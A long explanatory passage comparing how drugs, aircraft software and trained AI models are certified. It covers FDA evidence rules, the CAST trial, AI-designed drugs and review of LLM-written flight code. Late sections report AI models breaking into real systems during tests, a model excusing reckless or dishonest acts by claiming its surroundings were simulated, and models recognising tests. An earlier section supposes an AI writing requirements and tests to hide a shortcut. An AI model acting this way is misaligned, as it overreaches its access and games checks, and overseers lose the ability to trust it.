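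Skin allergy is the best-developed example of replacing animal tests. A chemical binds to skin proteins, which activates skin cells and then immune cells, and T cells that recognise the chemical then multiply. Separate laboratory tests cover the early steps, and researchers have checked their combined predictions against human and animal data. The FDA reports validated alternatives for skin allergy and for mutagenic impurities, where the harm usually begins with a known kind of chemical reaction. It has none yet for developmental toxicity or the effects of long-term use, which can begin in almost any organ and in many different ways.

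## Medicines: proving benefit without knowing the mechanism

Once a drug is judged safe enough to test in people, the company still has to prove that patients do better on it. US law does not require the company to explain why they do, so the argument for relying on testing alone is strongest at this step.

Until 1962, companies only had to show that a drug was safe. *The reliability of evidential pluralism in drug regulation* (Andreoletti and Pérez-González, 2024) recounts that Congress then added a requirement for substantial evidence that the drug works. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Qualified experts must be able to conclude from it that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label, but the definition of substantial evidence doesn't mention mechanism.

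A well-controlled study separates the drug's effect from everything else that could make patients seem better. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists three such influences: the disease may change on its own, patients may respond to being treated at all, and observers may see improvement because they hope for it.

### Why a trial needs no theory of the drug

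Suppose 1,000 people with migraine join a trial, and a computer assigns 500 of them at random to the drug and 500 to an identical-looking placebo. After three months, 250 people in the drug group have improved, compared with 200 in the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, the same 450 people would have improved whichever tablets they took, and 250 of them would have been assigned to the drug group by chance. The chance of a random split at least that favourable to the drug is about 1 in 1,000.

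That probability comes entirely from the random assignment, so a statistician can calculate it without knowing anything about migraine or the drug. Randomisation also tends to balance the groups for causes of recovery that nobody has thought of, which matching patients on known characteristics cannot do.

Blinding keeps the groups comparable after the assignment. If patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug, they can't treat the groups differently or judge them by different standards. Blinding can fail when a drug has an obvious side effect. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who guess they have the real drug may try harder, and the agency may then reject the trial as evidence, even if the randomisation was sound.

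Trials can prove benefit this way partly because the claim is modest. The migraine drug has to help an extra 10% of patients, and a trial of 1,000 people is enough to show that. Black-box testing is much worse at excluding rare harms. By the 3/n rule, the 500 people in the trial who took the drug could rule out a fatal side effect only if it struck more than about 1 in 170 patients.

### How many medicines have an unknown mechanism

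Regulators explicitly allow for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a prescription drug's label must summarise what is known about its mechanism, from the receptor up to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the label must include a statement about the lack of information, which is why modafinil's label has the sentence it does. The eCFR has a similar requirement for the labels of older drugs.

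*Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, 2012) is the usual source for how many approved drugs lack a known mechanism. It started from reports that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. A target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. The researchers predicted the missing targets by comparing the drugs' chemical structures with those of substances whose targets were known. They confirmed most of the predictions from published papers, and only 13 FDA-approved drugs still had no known target.

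*Identification and Validation of Carbonic Anhydrase II as the First Target* gives figures from the same work for drugs approved anywhere in the world. Of 1,431 drugs, 352 had no target in the databases. The method identified targets for 308 of these, leaving 44, or about 3% of the total. Many of the drugs that seemed unexplained therefore had targets that were only missing from the databases. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a database with about 4,000 approved drugs, most of which have a recorded mechanism.

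Knowing a drug's target doesn't fully explain how the drug works. The FDA approved the epilepsy drug levetiracetam in 1999, and researchers identified the protein it binds to, SV2A, in 2004. It is still unclear how this binding prevents seizures. Metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, reduces the amount of sugar the liver releases, but *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* still uses it as an example of a drug whose action is unclear. Drugs with no known target are rare, but researchers often can't fully explain how acting on a known target produces the benefit. Nobody has a good count of the drugs with this gap, because the count depends on how complete an explanation has to be.

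### CAST: a plausible mechanism that killed patients

Regulators also have a good reason not to accept a mechanism in place of a trial. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA had approved both drugs to treat irregular heart rhythms. Many doctors inferred that the drugs would also prevent deaths.

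The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Patients first took one of the study drugs openly, and the main trial included only those whose extra beats it suppressed. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. The supposed mechanism was therefore working in every participant.

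They stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in April 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, probably because they slowed electrical signals in damaged heart muscle, which can start a more dangerous rhythm than the one they suppressed. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which they also stopped early. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

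Doctors would have struggled to discover from their own patients that the drugs were causing deaths. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly, so each death looked like a result of the disease the drugs were meant to treat. Doctors needed the placebo group for comparison.

### Where the mechanism still matters

CAST shows the risk of relying on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as extra heartbeats or blood pressure that stand in for what patients care about. The FDA prefers direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive. It accepts a surrogate only with scientific evidence of how a drug's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on patients. Andreoletti and Pérez-González give fever as an example of a bad surrogate for pneumonia, because a drug can lower the fever while the infection continues.

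In 1992, under pressure for faster access to AIDS drugs, the FDA began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogate measures that are only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Companies must then run further trials to confirm it. Andreoletti and Pérez-González argue that mechanistic evidence partly makes up for the weaker statistics in these cases. It doesn't always do so reliably. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, although its two main trials disagreed about whether it helped patients. Its maker dropped it in 2024, before completing a confirmatory trial. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a randomised trial. The amyloid theory therefore had some merit, but the plaque scans could not show how much patients would benefit.

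Knowing the mechanism also helps a company choose which patients to enroll in a trial. About one in five breast cancers makes too much of a protein called HER2, which the drug trastuzumab targets. If the drug helps only those patients, a trial in all breast cancer patients would show about a fifth of the effect. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so that trial would have to be about 25 times as large. Without a test for HER2, the company might have concluded that the drug didn't work.

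The FDA sometimes accepts this kind of knowledge in place of a trial. It can approve a new dose or dosage form without another efficacy trial if the company shows that drug levels in the body remain similar, or that any differences shouldn't matter. It can also extend an approval from adults to children if the disease and the drug behave similarly in both.

Trials alone cannot cover every drug interaction, since 1,000 medicines form 499,500 pairs. Companies instead find out which enzymes clear a drug from the body. For example, the liver enzyme CYP3A4 clears terfenadine. Some antifungal drugs block this enzyme, so terfenadine can build up to levels that affect the heart. Once a company knows the enzyme, it can test the drug with one strong blocker and warn against taking it with others. A company can learn how a drug might become harmful in this way without knowing how the drug produces its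 benefit.

### Genetic evidence and the odds of success

Researchers can use human genetics to measure how much knowing the cause of a disease helps in developing drugs. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. They counted a drug programme as genetically supported if the gene for its target was linked to the disease the drug was meant to treat, or to a very similar one.

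Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to launch. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases, where researchers can be more confident which gene is responsible. This advantage hardly depended on how strongly the gene affected the disease. Minikel and colleagues suspect that genetics helps most with drugs that change the course of a disease and less with drugs that relieve symptoms such as pain.

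About 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. If programmes without genetic support succeed 9% of the time, those with it would succeed about 23% of the time, so roughly three in four would still fail. Genetic support makes a drug much more likely to succeed, but it is far from proof that the drug works.

The evidence is also mostly retrospective, since in most cases the genetic link did not prompt the drug programme. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that earlier studies of this kind leave the benefit of choosing targets by genetics unclear. However, *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found a matching pattern in trials that ended early, which had 27% lower odds of having genetic support.

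### From two trials to one

The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and the agency has used this option widely for cancer and rare diseases. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), roughly half of the drugs approved in 2025 were supported by one late-stage trial.

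In February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's biologics centre, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default, even for common diseases. They argued that biology had become precise enough that "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense" (quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). They also said the FDA might still want two trials for a drug whose mechanism was "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific".

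A calculation shows why the mechanism matters here. A trial commonly counts as positive if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well. Suppose a trial also detects 90% of drugs that do work. The share of positive results that are false then depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work:

| Drugs entering trials that work | False positives after one positive trial | False positives after two positive trials |
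|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |

A well-understood mechanism can move a drug from a lower row to a higher one. In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FDA warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when scientists understand neither the disease nor the drug well. A company could meet a stricter threshold by enrolling more patients. A single trial would need a threshold of 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%, to protect against chance results as well as two trials do.

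But a stricter threshold doesn't protect against a flaw in the trial's design. The FDA notes that two different trials are less likely than exact copies to share an unnoticed flaw.

The draft is more cautious about mechanistic evidence than the February announcement suggested. The strongest confirmation generally comes from other trials, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs in the same disease. Knowing the mechanism helps show that those trials are relevant. If a company has no such trials, its single trial has to be highly persuasive. The FDA discusses mechanistic evidence as confirmation in its own right under "regulatory flexibility", and expects the drug to act directly on a well-understood cause, such as a single faulty gene. Its 2023 draft listed mechanistic evidence as one of several ordinary types of confirmation, according to ECA Academy's *FDA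 issues draft Guidance on Confirmatory Evidence of Clinical Trials*.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) points out that companies still don't know exactly what makes a trial "highly persuasive" or when the FDA would relax or tighten the statistical threshold. By June, Makary and Prasad had both left their posts. The draft does not bind the agency or companies. The public could comment on it until 22 September 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA revises draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026).

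### Baby KJ and the plausible mechanism framework

For some patients even one conventional trial is impossible. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to get rid of ammonia. Without it, ammonia builds up and can severely damage the brain. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene editor to correct one faulty letter in his DNA and gave him the first dose in February 2025. He could then eat more protein, which the body partly turns into ammonia, while taking less medicine to control ammonia. His doctors did not take a liver biopsy because of the risk, so they had only indirect evidence that the editing had worked.

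No one could have run a randomised trial of a treatment for one child's mutation. In November 2025, Prasad and Makary, in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, used KJ's case to propose a way of approving such treatments. The FDA followed with draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), in February. Companies have to do five things:

- identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease
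- target that abnormality or a closely related step in the disease
- know how the disease develops without treatment
- confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target
- show that patients improved

The legal standard of substantial evidence stays the same. The FDA expects a small trial to meet it when combined with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory proof that the editor works. Patients can serve as their own comparison if the disease is predictable enough. For example, if every untreated child loses the ability to walk, a few treated children who start walking again can be convincing without a placebo group.

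The framework goes furthest when a company wants to extend an approval to another mutation in the same gene. A gene editor uses a short guide molecule to find the faulty DNA, so the company can aim the same editor at a different mutation by changing the guide. Under the draft, the company could add the new version to its approval without first testing it in patients. It would need laboratory evidence that the editor makes the right change and an assessment of whether it also cuts or alters DNA elsewhere.

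King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway"* (2025) questioned whether the original proposal was necessary. KJ was treated under expanded access, which already lets patients use unapproved drugs, with established protections and limits on what companies can charge. The firm also objected that patients can respond differently to the same treatment, and that ethics boards may not allow risky biopsies to confirm that editing worked. Arnold & Porter adds that many rare diseases will not qualify because nobody has described their untreated course well enough, and that it is unclear how the FDA will enforce promises to collect more data after approval. Comments on the draft were due by 27 April 2026, and the FDA lists it as not for implementation.

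### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about what it takes to establish that a treatment works. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, a view called evidential pluralism. Its supporters argue that evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out correlations that aren't causal. They also argue that only statistics can show a drug's overall effect, because the drug may act through mechanisms nobody knows about. In CAST, the drugs' known mechanism worked as expected, but another mechanism killed patients.

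Critics reply that scientists often have only fragmentary knowledge of biological mechanisms, and that a mechanism seen in the laboratory may behave differently in a patient. They also argue that requiring evidence of a drug's mechanism could delay good treatments. Teira and Andreoletti argued in 2019 that such a requirement could also give companies more room to present a weak drug as promising.

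Modafinil looks like a counterexample to pluralism, because the FDA established its benefit without an explanation of how it works. Pluralists can answer that scientists need only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that a good randomised trial can provide this evidence. This answer preserves pluralism but makes it much less demanding, because a regulator could satisfy it with trials alone. Pluralism would then no longer be an objection to approving drugs that nobody can explain.

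Andreoletti and Pérez-González suggest settling the practical question by looking at results, such as how well drugs approved under different evidence rules perform. That would be more informative than arguing from individual successes and failures, since each side has good examples. A fair comparison would still be difficult, because accelerated approval is reserved for serious diseases with few other treatments.

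### Removing the mechanism from the application

By the removal test, the answer depends on what the company offers as proof of benefit:

| Main evidence of benefit | Could the FDA approve the drug without knowing its working mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials of how patients feel, function or survive | Yes |
| Trials using a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure | Often, if earlier trials have tied the surrogate to patients' health |
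| Trials using a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit | Rarely, because the prediction usually rests on how the disease and drug work |
| One trial confirmed mainly by mechanistic evidence | Only if other evidence, such as a second trial, replaced it |
| A gene editor for a mutation not included in the trial | No |

Most familiar examples of unexplained drugs belong in the first row, and for these the testing-alone argument is right that a drug can be approved without knowing how it works. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to include a scientific rationale for the drug in its application, but the rationale can be a hypothesis that later turns out to be wrong.

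The exemption doesn't cover other knowledge of the drug's design. The label of an ordinary chemical drug must give its structural formula, and the rule has no alternative wording for a company that doesn't know the structure. The manufacturing duties also apply in full when a drug's mechanism is unknown.

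## Medicines and software designed by AI under the existing rules

An AI system can design a product without being part of it. Even if nobody can explain why a neural network proposed a particular molecule, chemists can determine the molecule's structure and test it in animals and people. Engineers can read a program that a language model wrote, but they can't read a trained model that is itself the product, such as a network that interprets X-rays. Arguments about AI and certification often treat these cases as the same. Regulators can handle AI-designed molecules and programs largely under the rules they already have.

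### A drug candidate from an AI system

An application for approval has to show what a drug is and what it does, but the company doesn't have to justify how it found the molecule. Chemists have found drugs by accident, or by screening thousands of compounds with little theory to guide them, and the FDA judged those drugs by the same standards as any others.

A current example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *AI Meets IPF* describes how the company used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company then ran a randomised, double-blind trial against a placebo, according to Kasianov (2025). After 12 weeks, MedPath reports, patients taking 60 mg a day could breathe out on average 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients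 on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the trial had 71 patients. They were split among four groups, so fewer than 20 took the 60 mg dose. AJMC adds that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive" and that the investigators wanted longer and larger trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a phase III trial in July, but its chief executive still spoke of success as an "if" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

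By the removal test, the FDA could still approve the drug if Insilico left out every record of how its software chose TNIK and designed the molecule, but not if it left out the molecule's structure, the manufacturing process or the trial results. Insilico can also name the drug's target, whereas the makers of modafinil could not do so with confidence. The FDA might examine an unusual molecule more closely, for example because the programs that predict DNA damage have little data on similar molecules, but this would be equally true if a chemist had designed it.

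Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that FDA approval "is not a prize for ingenuity". They expect faster discovery to create pressure for smaller trials and, in some cases, for skipping traditional efficacy trials.

### AI predictions offered as evidence

The FDA does ask about an AI model when the model's output is part of the case for the drug. Suppose a company trains a model to predict liver damage and wants to use its prediction in place of an animal study. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps for such a case:

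1. State the question, here whether the drug will injure the liver at the planned dose.
2. Define the model's exact role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
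7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the role.

The plan should describe the model, its data, its training and its evaluation. Explaining why the model made a particular prediction is not one of the seven steps. The FDA based part of this approach on an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers can usually read the equations in those models.

The guidance covers AI used to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, such as by predicting drug levels in patients, processing reports of side effects or choosing manufacturing conditions. It excludes drug discovery, and also the use of AI to write the application, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Insilico could therefore design a drug with one model without the FDA asking about that model, but have to justify using another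 to predict the drug's toxicity.

None of this is binding. The guidance was still officially listed as a draft in July 2026, although the FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2026 the agency published ten general principles developed with the European Medicines Agency. Its drug centre also plans guidance on checking AI-based systems used in manufacturing and clinical trials, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. But the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, who led AI policy at the drug centre in 2024, said it was unclear who now directs the agency-wide work, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

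In *Automating FDA Regulation* (2022), the law professor Mason Marks argues that the FDA lowers its standards when it accepts computer predictions in place of direct evidence. One of his examples is a simulated trial in which the FDA used images of 2,986 virtual patients to assess a new form of breast imaging. The 2025 draft partly addresses his objection by calling for stronger evidence where a wrong prediction would do more harm. As a further safeguard, Epstein and Niazi suggest testing such models against the outcomes of real patients and not just against other models.

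### Qualify the tool or check its output

Aircraft software developers have long used programs that write code. LDRA notes that DO-330, the companion to DO-178C on software tools, gives automated code generators as an example. Developers can qualify a code generator, which means producing enough evidence about it to skip some checks on its output, or they can leave it unqualified and check the output as if a person had written it.

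The evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on how much harm its mistakes could do. According to Rapita Systems, qualifying a tool that writes level A code takes almost as much rigour as level A software itself. A conventional code generator can meet this standard. It turns an engineer's diagram into code by fixed rules, so its makers can write a requirement for each kind of block in the diagram and trace the generator's own code to those requirements.

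A language model has no comparable list of rules. Its behaviour comes from its training, and the program that runs it mostly multiplies numbers. Testers could run every line of that program and learn almost nothing about whether the model writes correct flight software. *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the ELISA project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes AI output as probabilistic and a poor fit for a qualification process built on predictability. It concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the standard changes.

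The remaining option is to check the output, which European regulators appear willing to accept. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if its output is "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, a company that relies on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### Reviewing 200 lines from a language model

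Suppose a language model writes a 200-line function for the ground spoilers. The function compares three height sensors, drops any that has failed, and passes a height to the code that commands the spoilers. One requirement is to drop a sensor after five disagreements in a row. A reviewer still has to establish everything in the left-hand column:

| What the reviewer must establish | A mistake the function might contain |
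|---|---|
| It meets its low-level requirements | It drops a sensor after five disagreements in total, instead of five in a row |
| Every part traces to a requirement | The model added smoothing that nobody asked for |
| It fits the software's architecture | It changes a variable that another function also changes |
| It follows the coding standard | It requests new memory during flight |
| It is accurate and consistent | It divides by the number of working sensors, which can be zero |
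| It finishes in time | One loop runs much longer when two sensors fail together |
| Tests can check it | It contains a branch that no test input can reach |
| The compiled program passes its tests | It mishandles a sensor that sends no data |

The counting mistake is easy to miss from outside. If each sensor briefly disagrees about once every ten minutes, the function will drop a healthy sensor after roughly 50 minutes, but it will almost certainly pass a ten-minute test. A tester who knows the requirement can find the mistake in under a second by feeding in four disagreements, one good reading and one more disagreement, because the faulty code will then drop a sensor that should stay in use.

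The reviewer doesn't need to know how the model came to write the function. Human programmers make all these mistakes too, and DO-178C doesn't let a developer skip the checks because the programmer is good. Much of this checking remains even with conventional code generation. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project whose developers generated most of their code automatically, but still reviewed its traceability, accuracy and coding style, and wrote some code by hand to join the parts. A model can write 200 lines in seconds, so checking them takes most of the effort.

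Published trials of language models cover only some of these checks. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tested code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot against MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical software. The sensor function could follow all of these rules and still count disagreements wrongly. A broader review, *Culture Clashes* (2026), concludes that language models could help with almost every task in safety-critical engineering but remain prone to errors.

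### When AI also writes the requirements, tests and reviews

The case for checking the output depends on a competent person checking it against requirements that somebody understood. But companies may also use AI to write the requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that write both high-level and low-level requirements for airborne software. ELISA's slides also mention using AI to work out what existing code does and write the requirements afterwards.

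One of the main purposes of measuring test coverage is to expose unexplained code, such as the forgotten shortcut for extending the spoilers in the earlier example. Writing requirements from finished code could defeat that purpose. An AI system told to complete the file could write a requirement that describes the shortcut, then a test for it. Coverage would reach 100% and every trace would be in place. Under DO-178C, the new requirement would still have to go to the safety engineers, and anyone who knew what spoilers do in flight would reject it. If an AI system also did that review, it's possible that no person would read the requirement.

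DO-178C's rules on independent checks offer some protection, but they allow a tool to replace the second person. Rapita Systems notes that a company must qualify such a tool if it doesn't review the tool's output. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them usually needs only the lightest level of qualification, for which the company mainly has to define what the tool should do and show by testing that it does it. This is close to black-box testing, and it suits narrow jobs such as measuring test coverage.

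A company might try to qualify an AI reviewer this way by planting mistakes in code. If the reviewer caught all of 300 planted mistakes, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 1% for mistakes of that kind. But the AI programmer may make other kinds of mistakes, and the reviewer may share its blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's separate teams did. Suppose the programmer makes a dangerous mistake in one function in 100 and the reviewer misses one mistake in 20. If the misses are independent of the programmer's mistakes, one function in 2,000 is still dangerous after review. If the reviewer instead misses half of the programmer's mistakes because both systems learned from similar data, one function in 200 is. Using a different model or a person as the reviewer helps only to the extent that they don't share the programmer's blind spots.

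Accountability rules identify who is responsible for the product. An American manufacturer must certify to the FAA that it has complied with the rules, and a European design organisation needs enough experienced staff and an independent check of its compliance work. The FDA defines the sponsor of a trial as the person or entity that takes responsibility for it. None of these rules directly requires any one person to be able to explain the whole design. The FAA is stricter with its own staff, who may not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, according to AIN (2025).

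One reading of the existing rules is that they don't require a person to understand the design. No single person understands a whole airliner today, and DO-178C lets companies propose their own ways of meeting its objectives. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired when reading long documents. Some evidence may not depend on anyone understanding the code. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to turn written requirements into assertions that a separate tool tried to prove about the code. On this view, regulators should judge an AI-written file by the quality of its evidence and hold the company responsible if it is wrong.

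The opposing view is that the rules assume people understand the design because, when committees wrote them, only people could write requirements and review code. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency treats a designer who can readily explain every aspect of a system as the normal case. EASA warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training and the ability to override the system. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C relies on documents being complete and unambiguous but does not consistently require anyone to show that they are. This also supports the view, because somebody has been filling that gap, presumably engineers who knew what the documents were supposed to mean.

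Although the wording of the rules favours the permissive reading, the safety record supports the stricter one. DO-178C's good record comes from projects in which people wrote the requirements and argued about them, so it provides no evidence about projects in which nobody did. Medicines are less exposed to this problem, because an AI-written application still has to report what happened to real patients and real batches. Even so, an AI system may write the application, and the FDA's own language model, Elsa, may help to summarise it. An aviation authority could check for the problem with fairly little effort by choosing a few requirements from the file and asking the responsible engineer, without access to the AI system, what would happen to the aircraft if each one were wrong.

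## Trained AI models: which parts of the comparison hold

When an AI system writes a program for an aircraft, engineers can check the program before anyone flies with it. If the trained model is the product, they can't check its output in advance, because it produces new output for every user. The regulator would have to certify the model instead, and people know far more about some aspects of a large model than about others.

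### What developers know about a large model

Product identity is the easiest part to establish. A trained model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The developer can freeze the file and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit. Every copy is then identical, unlike batches of a drug, so users get the same model that was tested.

But people never use the weights alone. They use them with written instructions, search and programming tools, and filters that block dangerous requests, and the developer can change any of these quickly. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic investigated several cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run without the usual filters. It found that the filters would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. A certificate for a model would have to list its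 instructions, tools and filters as exactly as a type certificate lists part numbers.

For a medicine, identity also includes the manufacturing process. The equivalent for a model is the record of its training, which is much less informative. Anthropic searched its records for what had taught its model Claude Mythos 5 to explain away signs that its targets were real. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was only simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic never found a definite cause. Nobody can predict this kind of fault from a list of training tasks in the way that a chemist could have predicted the carcinogen in valsartan from the list of reagents.

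Trained models have no traceable function. Developers write long specifications of how their models should behave, but no requirement in them traces to a particular weight. Training adjusts the weights together, and a single weight can influence many unrelated answers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks for conventional software: the specification must match the requirements, the program must match the specification, and anything in the program that doesn't come from a requirement must be harmless. The third check usually concerns leftovers, such as the unused parts of a mathematics library, but in a trained model it would apply to every weight.

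Developers only partly understand how a trained model can fail. They know many ways it can go wrong, such as inventing facts, and can measure how often it does so in tests. Hazard analysts examine conventional systems by asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking what would happen if an output were a lie, or were biased or offensive. These questions help, but engineers can't trace a failure through a model's weights as they would through a fault tree, so they can't show that their list of failures is complete or that no single fault leads to disaster.

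A trained model's mechanism is partly known at best. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2025 that researchers had linked some concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but considered this well short of what certification needs. Anthropic's 2026 investigation used interpretability on a narrow question, whether Mythos 5's internal state matched its repeated written statements that its surroundings were simulated. The analysis "weakly suggested" that in some cases it did not. Pharmacologists who can confidently name a drug's target are in a better position, even if they don't know how acting on it produces the benefit.

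If other AI systems devised the model's architecture and training, the developer could identify the weights just as easily. The weights already have no traceable function, so that would not get worse. But people might no longer be able to rely on experience from earlier models. The FAA lets a manufacturer rely on old tests for a new wing only if the two wings are similar, and by that standard an unfamiliar architecture would count as new. Nor can anyone work out the reasons for the model's behaviour by reading its weights.

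Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* expects that AI systems asked to design cheaper successors will eventually choose ones that don't reason in words. Investigators would then lose their main evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They call the model's written reasoning crucial to understanding the incident, although they can't verify that it accurately reflects how the model reasoned.

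The three kinds of product compare as follows:

| | Aircraft system | Medicine | Large trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product identity | Required: drawings, part numbers, exact software version | Required: active substance, impurity limits, manufacturing process | Available for the weights; harder for the tools, instructions and filters around them |
| Traceable function | Required down to the code if failure could be major or worse | Required for each ingredient, but not for each atom | None for individual weights |
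| Failure knowledge | Required: graded failures, shared causes, no catastrophic single failure | Required: toxicity, safe doses, side effects in trials | Partial: known types of failure, with no way to show that the list is complete |
| Working mechanism | Usually known to the engineers; the buyer of a processor may not have its design | Often partly known; not required if trials show that patients benefit | Partial, with weak evidence even about single events |
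| Main evidence that it works | Analysis checked by tests | Randomised trials | Test scores and simulated tasks; trials for some narrow uses |
| Effect of a change | New assessment of whatever the change affects | New data, and approval in advance for major changes | A new version may behave quite differently |
| Can the product recognise a test? | Only if somebody builds that in | No | Sometimes |

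The closest match to a trained model in aviation is the closed processor. However, the chip maker's engineers have the processor's design, while nobody has the equivalent for the model.

### Where a trial can work

Some AI tools fit the medical comparison well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI model scored the images for risk and a single radiologist read most of them. The researchers could compare the two groups without anyone explaining how the model scored an image. According to results published in 2023, radiologists using the AI model found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% less reading.

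The trial could work because the task was narrow and a biopsy could confirm or rule out a suspected cancer. A radiologist still looked at every image, which limited the harm from the model's errors. Critics of the comparison with drugs point out the main weakness, which is that a model's results may not hold at another hospital. A regulator could reduce that problem by stating which scanners and patients the approval covers, as a drug label states the approved uses, and by asking for local checks elsewhere.

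For a few tools, developers can check the model more thoroughly than a trial would. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision in the air. A large table defines the right instruction for every situation on a grid of distances, angles and times, but full-size tables of this kind don't fit in the memory of current aircraft computers. A small neural network can reproduce at least 97% of the entries. The developers compare the network's answer with the table for every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a much smaller table, which the computer checks before using the network. The combination gives the right answer at every point on the grid.

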